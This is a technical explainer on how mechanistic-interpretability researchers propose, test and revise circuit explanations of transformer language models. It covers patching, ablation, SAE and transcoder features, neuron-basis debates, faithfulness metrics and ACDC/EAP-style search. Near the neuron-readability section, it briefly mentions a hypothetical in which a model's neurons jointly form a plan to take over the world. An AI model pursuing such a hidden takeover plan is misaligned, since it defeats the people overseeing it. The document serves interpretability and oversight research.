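# How circuit explanations of neural networks are proposed, tested and revised

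## Circuits, features and the cycle of proposing, testing and revising

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Engineers choose how a network learns, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. One common form of explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network, including the connections within it, that is thought to produce one particular behaviour, such as writing "is" rather than "are" after a singular subject. Researchers propose a circuit, predict what should happen if it is right, intervene in the network to test the prediction, and revise the circuit where the prediction fails.

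### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds to it, producing a running total called the residual stream.

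Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, read from the stream and write back to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, combines what it reads from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, puts each number through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and projects the result back to the stream's size. The entries in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

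Every component adds to the stream and none overwrites it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore writes the stream at any layer as the input embedding plus the outputs of all attention and MLP layers so far. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that for a fixed input mostly reweights the terms.) The sum lets researchers ask how much each component contributed to the final logits. It also means that an MLP in layer 2 can feed one in layer 5 directly, because the later MLP's input includes the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many circuit studies use, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. These 156 components form 11,298 pairs in which one component can feed the other.

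A circuit is a subgraph of this network of links. Its nodes are components, or finer units inside them, and its edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. Its boundary separates what it includes from what it leaves out. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D". At the first "urs", a previous-token head has written into the stream a mark that the preceding token was "D". At the second "D", an induction head attends to the position with that mark and raises the logit of the token there, "urs", as the next token. The two heads are the circuit's nodes, and the one edge that matters runs from the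 previous-token head to the induction head.

### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A circuit made of heads and MLP layers shows where a computation happens but doesn't show much about what is computed, because one MLP layer takes part in many tasks. Single neurons are a finer unit, but many appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them harder to label than a neuron that responds only to the colour blue. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make a circuit diagram ambiguous, because an edge leaving the cat-and-car neuron could represent either thing.

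The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in activation space associated with some recognisable property of the input or output. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network with two neurons and three features could point the features 120 degrees apart. Each feature then has its own direction, but at least one neuron responds to all three. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

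If features are directions and not neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. Dictionary learning does this by training a second, smaller network to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its decomposition of an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

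Each v is a feature's direction, each f is the strength of that feature on this input, b is a constant bias, and ε is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reproduce. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input, because training penalises their total as well as the size of the error. For example, in two dimensions, suppose v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0.6, 0.8), with strengths 2 and 1 and no bias. The reconstruction is then (2.6, 0.8). If the true activation is (2.7, 0.7), the error is (0.1, −0.1).

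Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with 64 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions. The error still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Circuits built from features usually represent this error as an error node, which has an effect but no readable meaning. Features also come without labels, so a person or another model has to look at the texts on which a feature is strong and guess what they have in common. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. It is safer to treat SAE features as one workable way of dividing up the activations than as the model's true parts.

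An SAE reconstructs an activation at a single place in the network, so it leaves out the step that computed it. A transcoder models that step by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input through a small number of active features, which then replace the MLP's own neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer 5 is therefore a sum over features from layers 1 to 5. As a result, the circuit doesn't need a chain of near-identical features, one per layer, that only pass the same information along. However, cross-layer transcoders are larger. A 12-layer model needs 78 sets of output directions, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders. Neither kind of transcoder models how attention heads determine which positions to attend to.

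Recent work again supports using neurons as the units of circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and traced circuits through them directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons were readable all along. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a pointed, V-shaped contour in both pictures. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these sides have one main function. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% of a sample of 500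 neurons, compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023.

Those percentages come from different tools and standards, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like gain. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from a complete picture. His objection is especially relevant to circuits, because a neuron's minor role may be the one it plays in the behaviour under study. Still, researchers can no longer assume that a circuit needs a dictionary. The definitions and tests below apply to either choice of unit.

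### Patching and ablation

A feature's label and a head's attention pattern provide only correlational evidence, so researchers test whether a component matters by changing it. In activation patching, they replace one activation with the value it took in another run of the model. Rai and colleagues use the prompt "The capital city of France is", which the model completes with "Paris", and a second prompt about Italy, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the France prompt with a single component's activation swapped for its Italy value, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If the logit of "Paris" exceeded that of "Rome" by 4 before the swap and by 1 after it, the component has an indirect effect of −3 on that difference. Repeating this for other components shows which ones the answer depends on. Researchers can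 also put a France value into the Italy run and measure how far it restores "Paris", which shows which components are enough to bring that answer back.

Ablation removes a component's information rather than replacing it with information from a specific other prompt. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead replaced the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging keeps what is the same across the set and removes what varies, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. For example, averaging a noun's activation over singular and plural sentences removes its number but keeps the fact that it is a noun. However, if a component's activations lie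 around a circle, their average is at the centre, a value the model never produces. Substituting the activation from another randomly chosen prompt avoids this problem but brings in that prompt's content.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching tests individual parts of a circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a whole circuit, which later work has kept with some changes to the formulas.

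Faithfulness concerns whether the circuit alone does what the full model does. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the behaviour with some number m, often a difference between two logits averaged over many prompts. Marks and colleagues place the result on a scale between the fully ablated model and the intact one:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 2.5. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), which is 0.8. Dividing 2.5 by 3.0 would give 0.83, but the same method would give the empty circuit 0.17 instead of 0. Faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might score 3.5, for a faithfulness of 1.2, and it would match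 the model less closely than a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.0.

A faithful circuit can still miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses, including backups. Researchers test for completeness in two ways, both of which would detect the missing sub-circuit in this example. Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit and measure the faithfulness of the rest of the model, its complement, which should be near 0 if the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, in which removing any subset of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two with similar scores. The complement test is the special case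 in which the subset is the whole circuit.

The two definitions of completeness can give different results when a backup outside the circuit depends on the circuit. Suppose a circuit has a detector that feeds a writer, and a spare writer outside the circuit reads the same detector but acts only when the first writer is inactive. Ablating the whole circuit disables the detector too, so the spare has no input, the rest of the model fails at the task, and the circuit looks complete. If only the first writer is removed, the full model still works through the spare and might score 2.8, while the circuit drops to 0.5. Only the stricter definition exposes this gap, because it compares the full model with the circuit after removing each possible subset of the circuit's parts from both. A circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample or search for the subsets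 whose removal does the most damage.

Minimality tests for the opposite fault, which is including parts that do nothing. Ablating each part by itself isn't enough, because in the model with twin sub-circuits no single part would seem to matter. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part as necessary if there is at least one set of other parts such that, once that set is removed, removing the part as well changes the score substantially. Each part of a twin passes this test because it is needed once the other twin is removed.

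Researchers add components to a circuit to make it complete, and leave components out to keep it minimal and its diagram readable. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### From hand-drawn circuits to attribution graphs

Researchers were extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the early 1990s, but the present line of work starts with Chris Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 traced circuits by hand through image models. Work on induction heads in language models followed. Wang and colleagues then traced a circuit for picking the indirect object of a sentence, working backwards from the logits one group of heads at a time. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, which patches one edge after another and discards those whose effect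 falls below a threshold. ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge, and a faster method, edge attribution patching, soon used gradients to estimate all the effects at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. The nodes in these circuits were still heads and MLP layers. Marks and colleagues used SAE features instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described their team's approach as finding features first and then the circuits they form. The company's attribution graphs apply this approach to single prompts, using features from cross-layer transcoders.

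### The cycle

Whatever the units and the search method, the work goes round in the same way. The induction circuit can serve as the example.

1. Fix the question. This means naming the model, the behaviour, the prompts, the number to measure and the units of the circuit. Rai and colleagues add that the model should perform the task reliably, since otherwise there may be no settled mechanism to find. Here the question is how the model comes to predict "urs" after the second "D".

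2. Propose a circuit. A list of important nodes is not yet an explanation, and each node and edge needs a role. The proposal is that one head marks each position with the token before it, and that another searches for the mark and copies what it finds.

3. Predict. Before running anything, the researcher writes down what each intervention should do. If the previous-token head's output at "urs" comes from a text in which some other token stood before "urs", the induction head should attend to "urs" less, and the logit of "urs" should fall. Patching heads outside the circuit should change little.

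4. Intervene, and compare the result with the prediction. The direction and size of the change both count, as does whether it travelled by the proposed route.

5. Revise. If the logit hardly moves, another head may be doing the same job, and the boundary should widen to take it in. If the logit falls while the induction head's attention stays put, the previous-token head matters by some other path, and the edge is wrong even though both nodes may be right.

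6. Decide whether to stop. The answer depends on the claim. "These two heads contribute to the prediction" needs far less support than "this is how the model continues repeated names".

Step 3 is the easiest to skip, because an intervention produces a number whether or not anyone predicted it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a valid mechanistic explanation to make testable predictions. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning hard to adjust to fit a contrary result. Revising a circuit risks this kind of adjustment, because each redrawn boundary fits the failures that prompted it. Passing on those same prompts is therefore weak evidence, and the revised circuit needs fresh predictions on prompts that weren't used to develop it.

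## Choosing the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the units

A search for a circuit will find some set of components for almost any question, even a badly posed one. Researchers therefore first choose the behaviour to explain, the prompts that represent it, the metric that measures it and the units from which to build the circuit. A mistake in any of these choices is hard to catch later because tests of the finished circuit usually reuse the same prompts and metric.

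### A behaviour that the model has

To measure a broad behaviour such as subject-verb agreement, researchers need to narrow it to one prediction, such as whether the model gives "are" a higher logit than "is" straight after "The parents". The competing answers should each be a single token, because the usual metrics use only the model's scores for the next token.

The model also has to be good at the task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studies four tasks but uses each model only on those where it is reasonably accurate, which leaves two for GPT-2 small. It helps to check accuracy separately for each correct answer, because a model that outputs "are" after every subject is right on half of a balanced set of prompts even though it has no subject-verb agreement mechanism to find.

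A narrow margin causes trouble even when accuracy is fine, because the denominator of faithfulness is the gap between the full model's score and the fully ablated model's. If the full model scores 0.3, the ablated model 0.1 and the circuit 0.5, faithfulness is 2.0. If the full model scores 3.0 and the circuit 3.2, with the ablated model still at 0.1, the circuit again exceeds the full model by 0.2, but faithfulness is only 1.07. Extreme faithfulness values late in a project often indicate that the model barely performed the task.

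### What a contrast pair makes visible

A contrast pair is two prompts that differ only in the property under study. Arora and colleagues use a subject-verb agreement benchmark that pairs "The parents" with "The parent", which changes the correct verb from "are" to "is". Harder templates put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the researchers searched for the circuit on 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others.

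The pair enters the search through the score that each unit receives. For a neuron with activation v, a typical score is

score = (v on the plural prompt − v on the singular prompt) × (change in the metric per unit of v)

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 6 on both prompts, and each unit of activation raises the "are"-minus-"is" difference by 0.5. The neuron has a large effect on the output, but its score is 0 because its activation is the same on both prompts. Another neuron has an activation of 2 on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular one, with an effect of 0.4 per unit. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so it is included in the circuit while the first neuron is left out, despite having a larger effect. Activation patching also misses the first neuron, because swapping two identical activations changes nothing.

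Changing only the subject's number therefore exposes the parts that carry number and hides whatever both prompts share, such as recognising a noun or expecting a verb. Some of what it hides would ordinarily count as part of agreement. Suppose an attention head carries the subject's number to the position where the verb is due. The head gets a high score because its output differs between the prompts. But whatever makes it attend to "secretaries" instead of "cars" works identically in both prompts and gets no score.

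To study that step, a researcher could compare "The secretary near the cars" with "The cars near the secretary", which use the same words but swap the nouns' roles. The noun at each position changes too, so parts of the model that merely recognise cars will also score on the metric. No single pair reveals every part of the computation, so the claim should cover only what the pair contrasts. A pair that differs only in number supports "this is how the subject's number reaches the verb", which is narrower than "this is how the model chooses a verb".

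The two prompts in a pair should also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, patching position 5 puts one word's activation where a different word belongs. The prompts should differ in only one property. "The parents" and "The dog" differ in both grammatical number and meaning, so the circuit will include parts that recognise dogs. The mistake shows later, when those parts have no effect on pairs that differ only in number.

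Many behaviours have no natural counterpart prompt, so Arora and colleagues also tested an unpaired version, which replaces the second activation in the formula with zero. In the example above, the two neurons would then score 3.0 and 0.8, so the scores would include the machinery that the paired comparison hid. However, the resulting circuit mixes what is specific to the behaviour with what the model does on nearly any sentence.

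### One task may need several circuits

Search methods usually average each edge's score over the whole set of prompts, which makes sense only if the model handles every prompt in the same way. Suppose the behaviour depends on one edge for 90 of 100 prompts and on a different edge for the other 10, with an effect of 1 in each case. The average scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.2 drops the second edge even though the behaviour depends on it for 10 prompts.

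When the cutoff keeps more edges, the search merges the mechanisms instead. Rai and colleagues showed this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model outputs what one box contains. They kept the top 5% of edges each time. The circuit found on addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixed set scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, which is better than the 0.60 of the circuit found on entity binding alone, so a researcher could not tell from its faithfulness that it contained two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding one.

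They then looked for the same problem inside single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter while keeping the task the same. For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. Across three models this gave 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
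|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts where the answer was the first object and 0.27 on prompts where it was the eighth.

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall result that fewer than a third transfer both ways mostly reflects that task. In sequence completion, the task usually associated with the induction circuit, the circuits transferred every time. Any shortfall larger than the noise in the scores counts as a "failure", even if it is much smaller than the drop from 0.93 to 0.27. When only one circuit transfers, the model may be using one mechanism that contains the other. The best evidence for separate mechanisms is the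 pairs in which neither circuit works on the other's prompts. There are only seven of these, but they occur in the heavily studied indirect-object task and in all three models.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching. They score every edge on every prompt and, for each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each prompt's marks to 20 numbers, cluster similar prompts with a standard algorithm, and run an ordinary circuit search on each group. The clustering doesn't use task labels, but when they tested it on GPT-2 with a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts, it produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks.

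Within a single task the method is less reliable, and its groups are best used as guesses to test. It put the two variants into different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. The resulting circuits split cleanly by variant in four of those pairs, while a random division of the prompts produced some such split in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently beat random division. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the algorithm's own estimate split these smaller sets too finely, and someone studying a new behaviour won't know that number.

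A precaution that takes less work is to write two or three variants of the task at the start and report faithfulness separately for each. A sharp drop on one variant shows a problem that the average obscured. Similar scores across variants don't show that the circuit is unique, because different circuits can explain even a fixed set of prompts.

### The number to measure

Most circuit studies measure the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, the probability of the right answer, or the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after an intervention. The KL divergence is the average of log(old probability / new probability) over all tokens, weighted by the old probability. It is 0 when the intervention changes none of the probabilities.

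The three can disagree badly. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and an intervention that raises all their logits, but the third one most:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct token | 5 | 6 |
| Logit of the wrong token | 2 | 3 |
| Logit of the third token | 4 | 8 |
| Logit difference, correct minus wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Probability of the correct token | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The intervention leaves the logit difference unchanged at 3, which means the correct token is still about 20 times as probable as the wrong one. But the model no longer gives the correct answer, because a third token now has a probability of 0.88. The KL divergence is about 1.0, measured with natural logarithms, which indicates a large change.

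The logit difference between "is" and "are" ignores a component that makes an adverb more likely than either verb. This is appropriate when studying how the model chooses between the two verbs, because the component is irrelevant to that choice, but it is a serious fault when the claim is that a circuit produces the right answer.

Probability has a different weakness: it saturates. If the logits are 10, 2 and 0, and removing a component lowers the correct token's logit from 10 to 6, the logit difference halves from 8 to 4, but the correct token's probability falls only from above 0.999 to 0.98. Ranking components by their effect on probability would put this one near the bottom. Logit differences also suit the residual stream's structure because, for a fixed input, the contributions of separate components to a logit difference add up, unlike their contributions to a probability.

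KL divergence covers the whole output, so it fits claims that a circuit reproduces everything the model does on a prompt. It also penalises a circuit for doing the task better than the model, whereas the logit difference rewards this. But KL divergence is positive whether an intervention makes the right answer more or less likely, so it can't show whether a component helps or hinders.

Some prompts have no single wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted from the correct answer's. When Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they measured the sum of the five highest logits. This sum includes the contribution of neurons that promote capitals in general. If they had measured the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento", that contribution would largely have cancelled out, and the circuit would have lacked the step that promotes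 capitals. It is sensible to search with the metric that fits the claim and to record a second one. If an intervention leaves the logit difference unchanged but the correct token's probability falls sharply, the researcher knows to check what the model now predicts.

### The units of the circuit

The remaining choice is how finely to divide the model.

| Unit | Size of the circuit | Readability | Cost | What stays unexplained |
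|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | Small, often a few dozen nodes | Fair for heads, poor for MLP layers | No training | What happens inside each node |
| MLP neurons | About 200 for agreement in an 8-billion-parameter model | Disputed | No training | Neurons' minor roles, and why heads attend where they do |
| SAE features | About as small as with neurons | Often good, but labels need testing | A dictionary for each place studied | Reconstruction error, and the steps inside MLP layers |
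| Transcoder features | Few active features per layer | Often good, but labels need testing | A dictionary for every MLP layer | Reconstruction error, and why heads attend where they do |

Attention heads and layers are good units to start with when studying where information travels. If an MLP layer turns out to matter, the analysis needs finer units, because knowing that layer 9 contributes reveals little about what it computes.

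SAE features are easier to read, but they make paths through an MLP layer hard to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that one feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. An early feature affects a later one through all of these neurons, and the effect can change from prompt to prompt, so the circuit becomes unmanageably large. Transcoders avoid this because fixed weights connect their features, though they need more training and introduce an approximation error of their own.

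### The renewed case for neurons

Using neurons as the units of a circuit requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers had set neurons aside partly because neuron circuits seemed to need far too many nodes. Arora and colleagues found that much of this impression arose because earlier studies measured the MLP layer's output, after the neurons' values have been projected back into the residual stream. Suppose only one neuron is active, with a value of 5, and its output direction is (0.3, −0.5, 0.2). The layer's output is (1.5, −2.5, 1.0), so one active neuron looks like three active units. Measuring the neurons before the projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

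A better scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap with SAEs and needs one backward pass through the model instead of the older method's ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement benchmark.

This is good evidence about circuit size on short template sentences, but weaker evidence about readability. For the Dallas question, the automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning five of the groups up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but doing the same to the "state" group did not. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret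 easily.

Several studies from late 2026 examine readability. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames the most confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in the model's design. Retraining it with a better architecture, at the same size and on the same data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing that remains to neurons picking up related features during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy".

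The measurements behind the essay come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and the descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons mix meanings. Average loss can also change little even if a particular behaviour relies on the weak activations, so a circuit study would have to check how removing them affects the behaviour it explains.

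*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle John. Its automatic description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron that adds different concepts in different texts is hard to describe with a single label, but a circuit for one prompt needs only the concept the neuron adds on that prompt.

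They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons tend to represent related concepts. Neuron circuits for facts are therefore likely to be large but made of parts that can be interpreted individually.

Critics accept much of the data but dispute what it shows. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 2023 count of interpretable neurons included only the 5,203 of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half the variance. Cammarata says the newer 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. A determined reader might find a unifying idea for any neuron after the fact. The reinterpreted cat-and-car neuron holds up fairly well against this worry because the new label can be used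 to make predictions. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

Neel Nanda's concern about completeness is harder to answer. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Readable labels on both neurons would not reveal the plan. Dictionary features can combine in the same way, so the example supports tracing and testing circuits, whatever their units, more than it supports using dictionaries.

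On current evidence, neurons are a sensible default for the MLP part of a circuit, and anyone who trains a dictionary should show that it improves on them. Arora and colleagues note that Anthropic's team did not report comparing cross-layer transcoders with neurons, at least not using the same tracing method. Attention is a separate problem, and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to end up with different tools for the residual stream, the MLP layers and attention.

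A poor choice of units usually becomes clear when researchers try to label the circuit. If most of the influence passes through error nodes, the dictionary doesn't suit these prompts, and neurons may work better. If hundreds of neurons remain and no grouping of them predicts what an intervention will do, researchers could try a dictionary, or return to heads and layers and make a more modest claim.

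## Proposing a circuit by scoring sparse autoencoder features

After choosing the prompts, the metric and the units, researchers must find the few units and connections that matter among many thousands. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues find them by estimating how much the metric would change if each SAE feature took the value it has on the other prompt of a contrast pair. They adapted the estimate from methods built for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers.

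### Testing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, short for automatic circuit discovery. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, testing each node's incoming edges in turn. To test an edge, ACDC replaces its activation with the one from a contrasting prompt and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's, usually by KL divergence. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge and runs the next test on the smaller network.

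With a threshold of 0.05, the procedure removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12, but keeps it if the divergence would rise from 0.12 to 0.30. Small increases can add up, because each test measures only the increase from one more removal. Fifty removals that each add 0.02 raise the divergence by 1.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering the complete circuits that researchers had already traced by hand for two tasks. But Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, say it recovered most of a circuit.

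The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every edge needs its own run of the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. This is more than the 11,298 pairs of heads and MLP layers because it includes edges from the token embedding and to the logits, and because each head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer.

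### Estimating the effects with gradients

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these runs with an estimate of the same form as the neuron scores described earlier. The change in the metric per unit of an activation is called the gradient, and a single backward pass computes it for every activation in the model. EAP uses the gradient on the original prompt:

estimated effect = gradient on the original prompt × (value on the other prompt − value on the original prompt)

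For an edge, the two values are the sender's outputs, and the gradient is the one at the receiver's input.

This linear estimate is exact if the metric changes at a constant rate, but it can fail badly if the rate varies. For example, the metric m = min(a, 1) rises with a until it levels off at 1. If a goes from 2 to 0, m falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But m is flat at a = 2, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. The estimate can also be too large. If a goes from 0.5 to 3, m rises by only 0.5, but the gradient at 0.5 is 1, so the estimate is 2.5.

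Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two values. From 2 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × (−2) gives the right answer, −1. In practice, researchers average over a few points, which makes the result approximate. Points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 have gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4 and give an estimate of −0.8.

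Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients in EAP-IG, which takes gradients at five blends of the two prompts' input embeddings. The same five runs are used to score every edge. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence. Plain EAP doesn't, because it takes the gradient on the original prompt, where the unaltered model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is 0 for every edge. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits built from real patching scores were sometimes more faithful than either.

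*RelP* (Jafari and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of flat gradients without evaluating several points. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed ratio. At a = 2, min(a, 1) outputs 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and the estimated effect of reducing a to 0 is −1. This is still an approximation. If a fell only to 1.5, m wouldn't change, but the estimated effect would be −0.25.

Scoring each part separately creates a different problem, because one part can compensate for the loss of another. Suppose m = min(a + b, 1), and a and b are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. Changing either one alone leaves m at 1, so even real patching scores both at 0. A threshold then removes both, and m falls to 0. ACDC would remove a, then keep b because removing it too would change m. The resulting circuit works but omits the backup. EAP-IG changes a and b together when it blends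 the inputs, so it scores each at −0.5.

The top-ranked edges may also fail to connect the input to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from ACDC recovered 79–99%. That comparison simply took the highest-scoring edges. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from the same kind of scores by choosing edges with a greedy search and then removing any nodes left without inputs or outputs.

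### From components to features

Marks and colleagues apply these estimates to SAE features. Their method has five steps.

1. Insert the SAEs. For Pythia-70M they used 19: one for the token embeddings, and one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of all six layers. Every feature at every token position becomes a node, and so does every error, which keeps the model's output exactly the same. Leaving the errors out would change the model under study. Replacing the residual stream after just one layer with its reconstruction raised Pythia's prediction loss by between 0.24 and 0.58, depending on the layer.

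2. Run both prompts of each pair, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and store the activations and gradients. The metric here is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

3. Estimate each node's indirect effect, average it over the pairs, and keep the nodes whose average is above a threshold in either direction. Suppose a plural-noun feature goes from 0 to 3 between the prompts and the average gradient along the way is 0.4. Its effect is 1.2, well above a threshold of 0.1. The linear estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so the researchers used integrated gradients with ten points. They moved each activation separately, which is slower than blending the inputs because it has to be done layer by layer.

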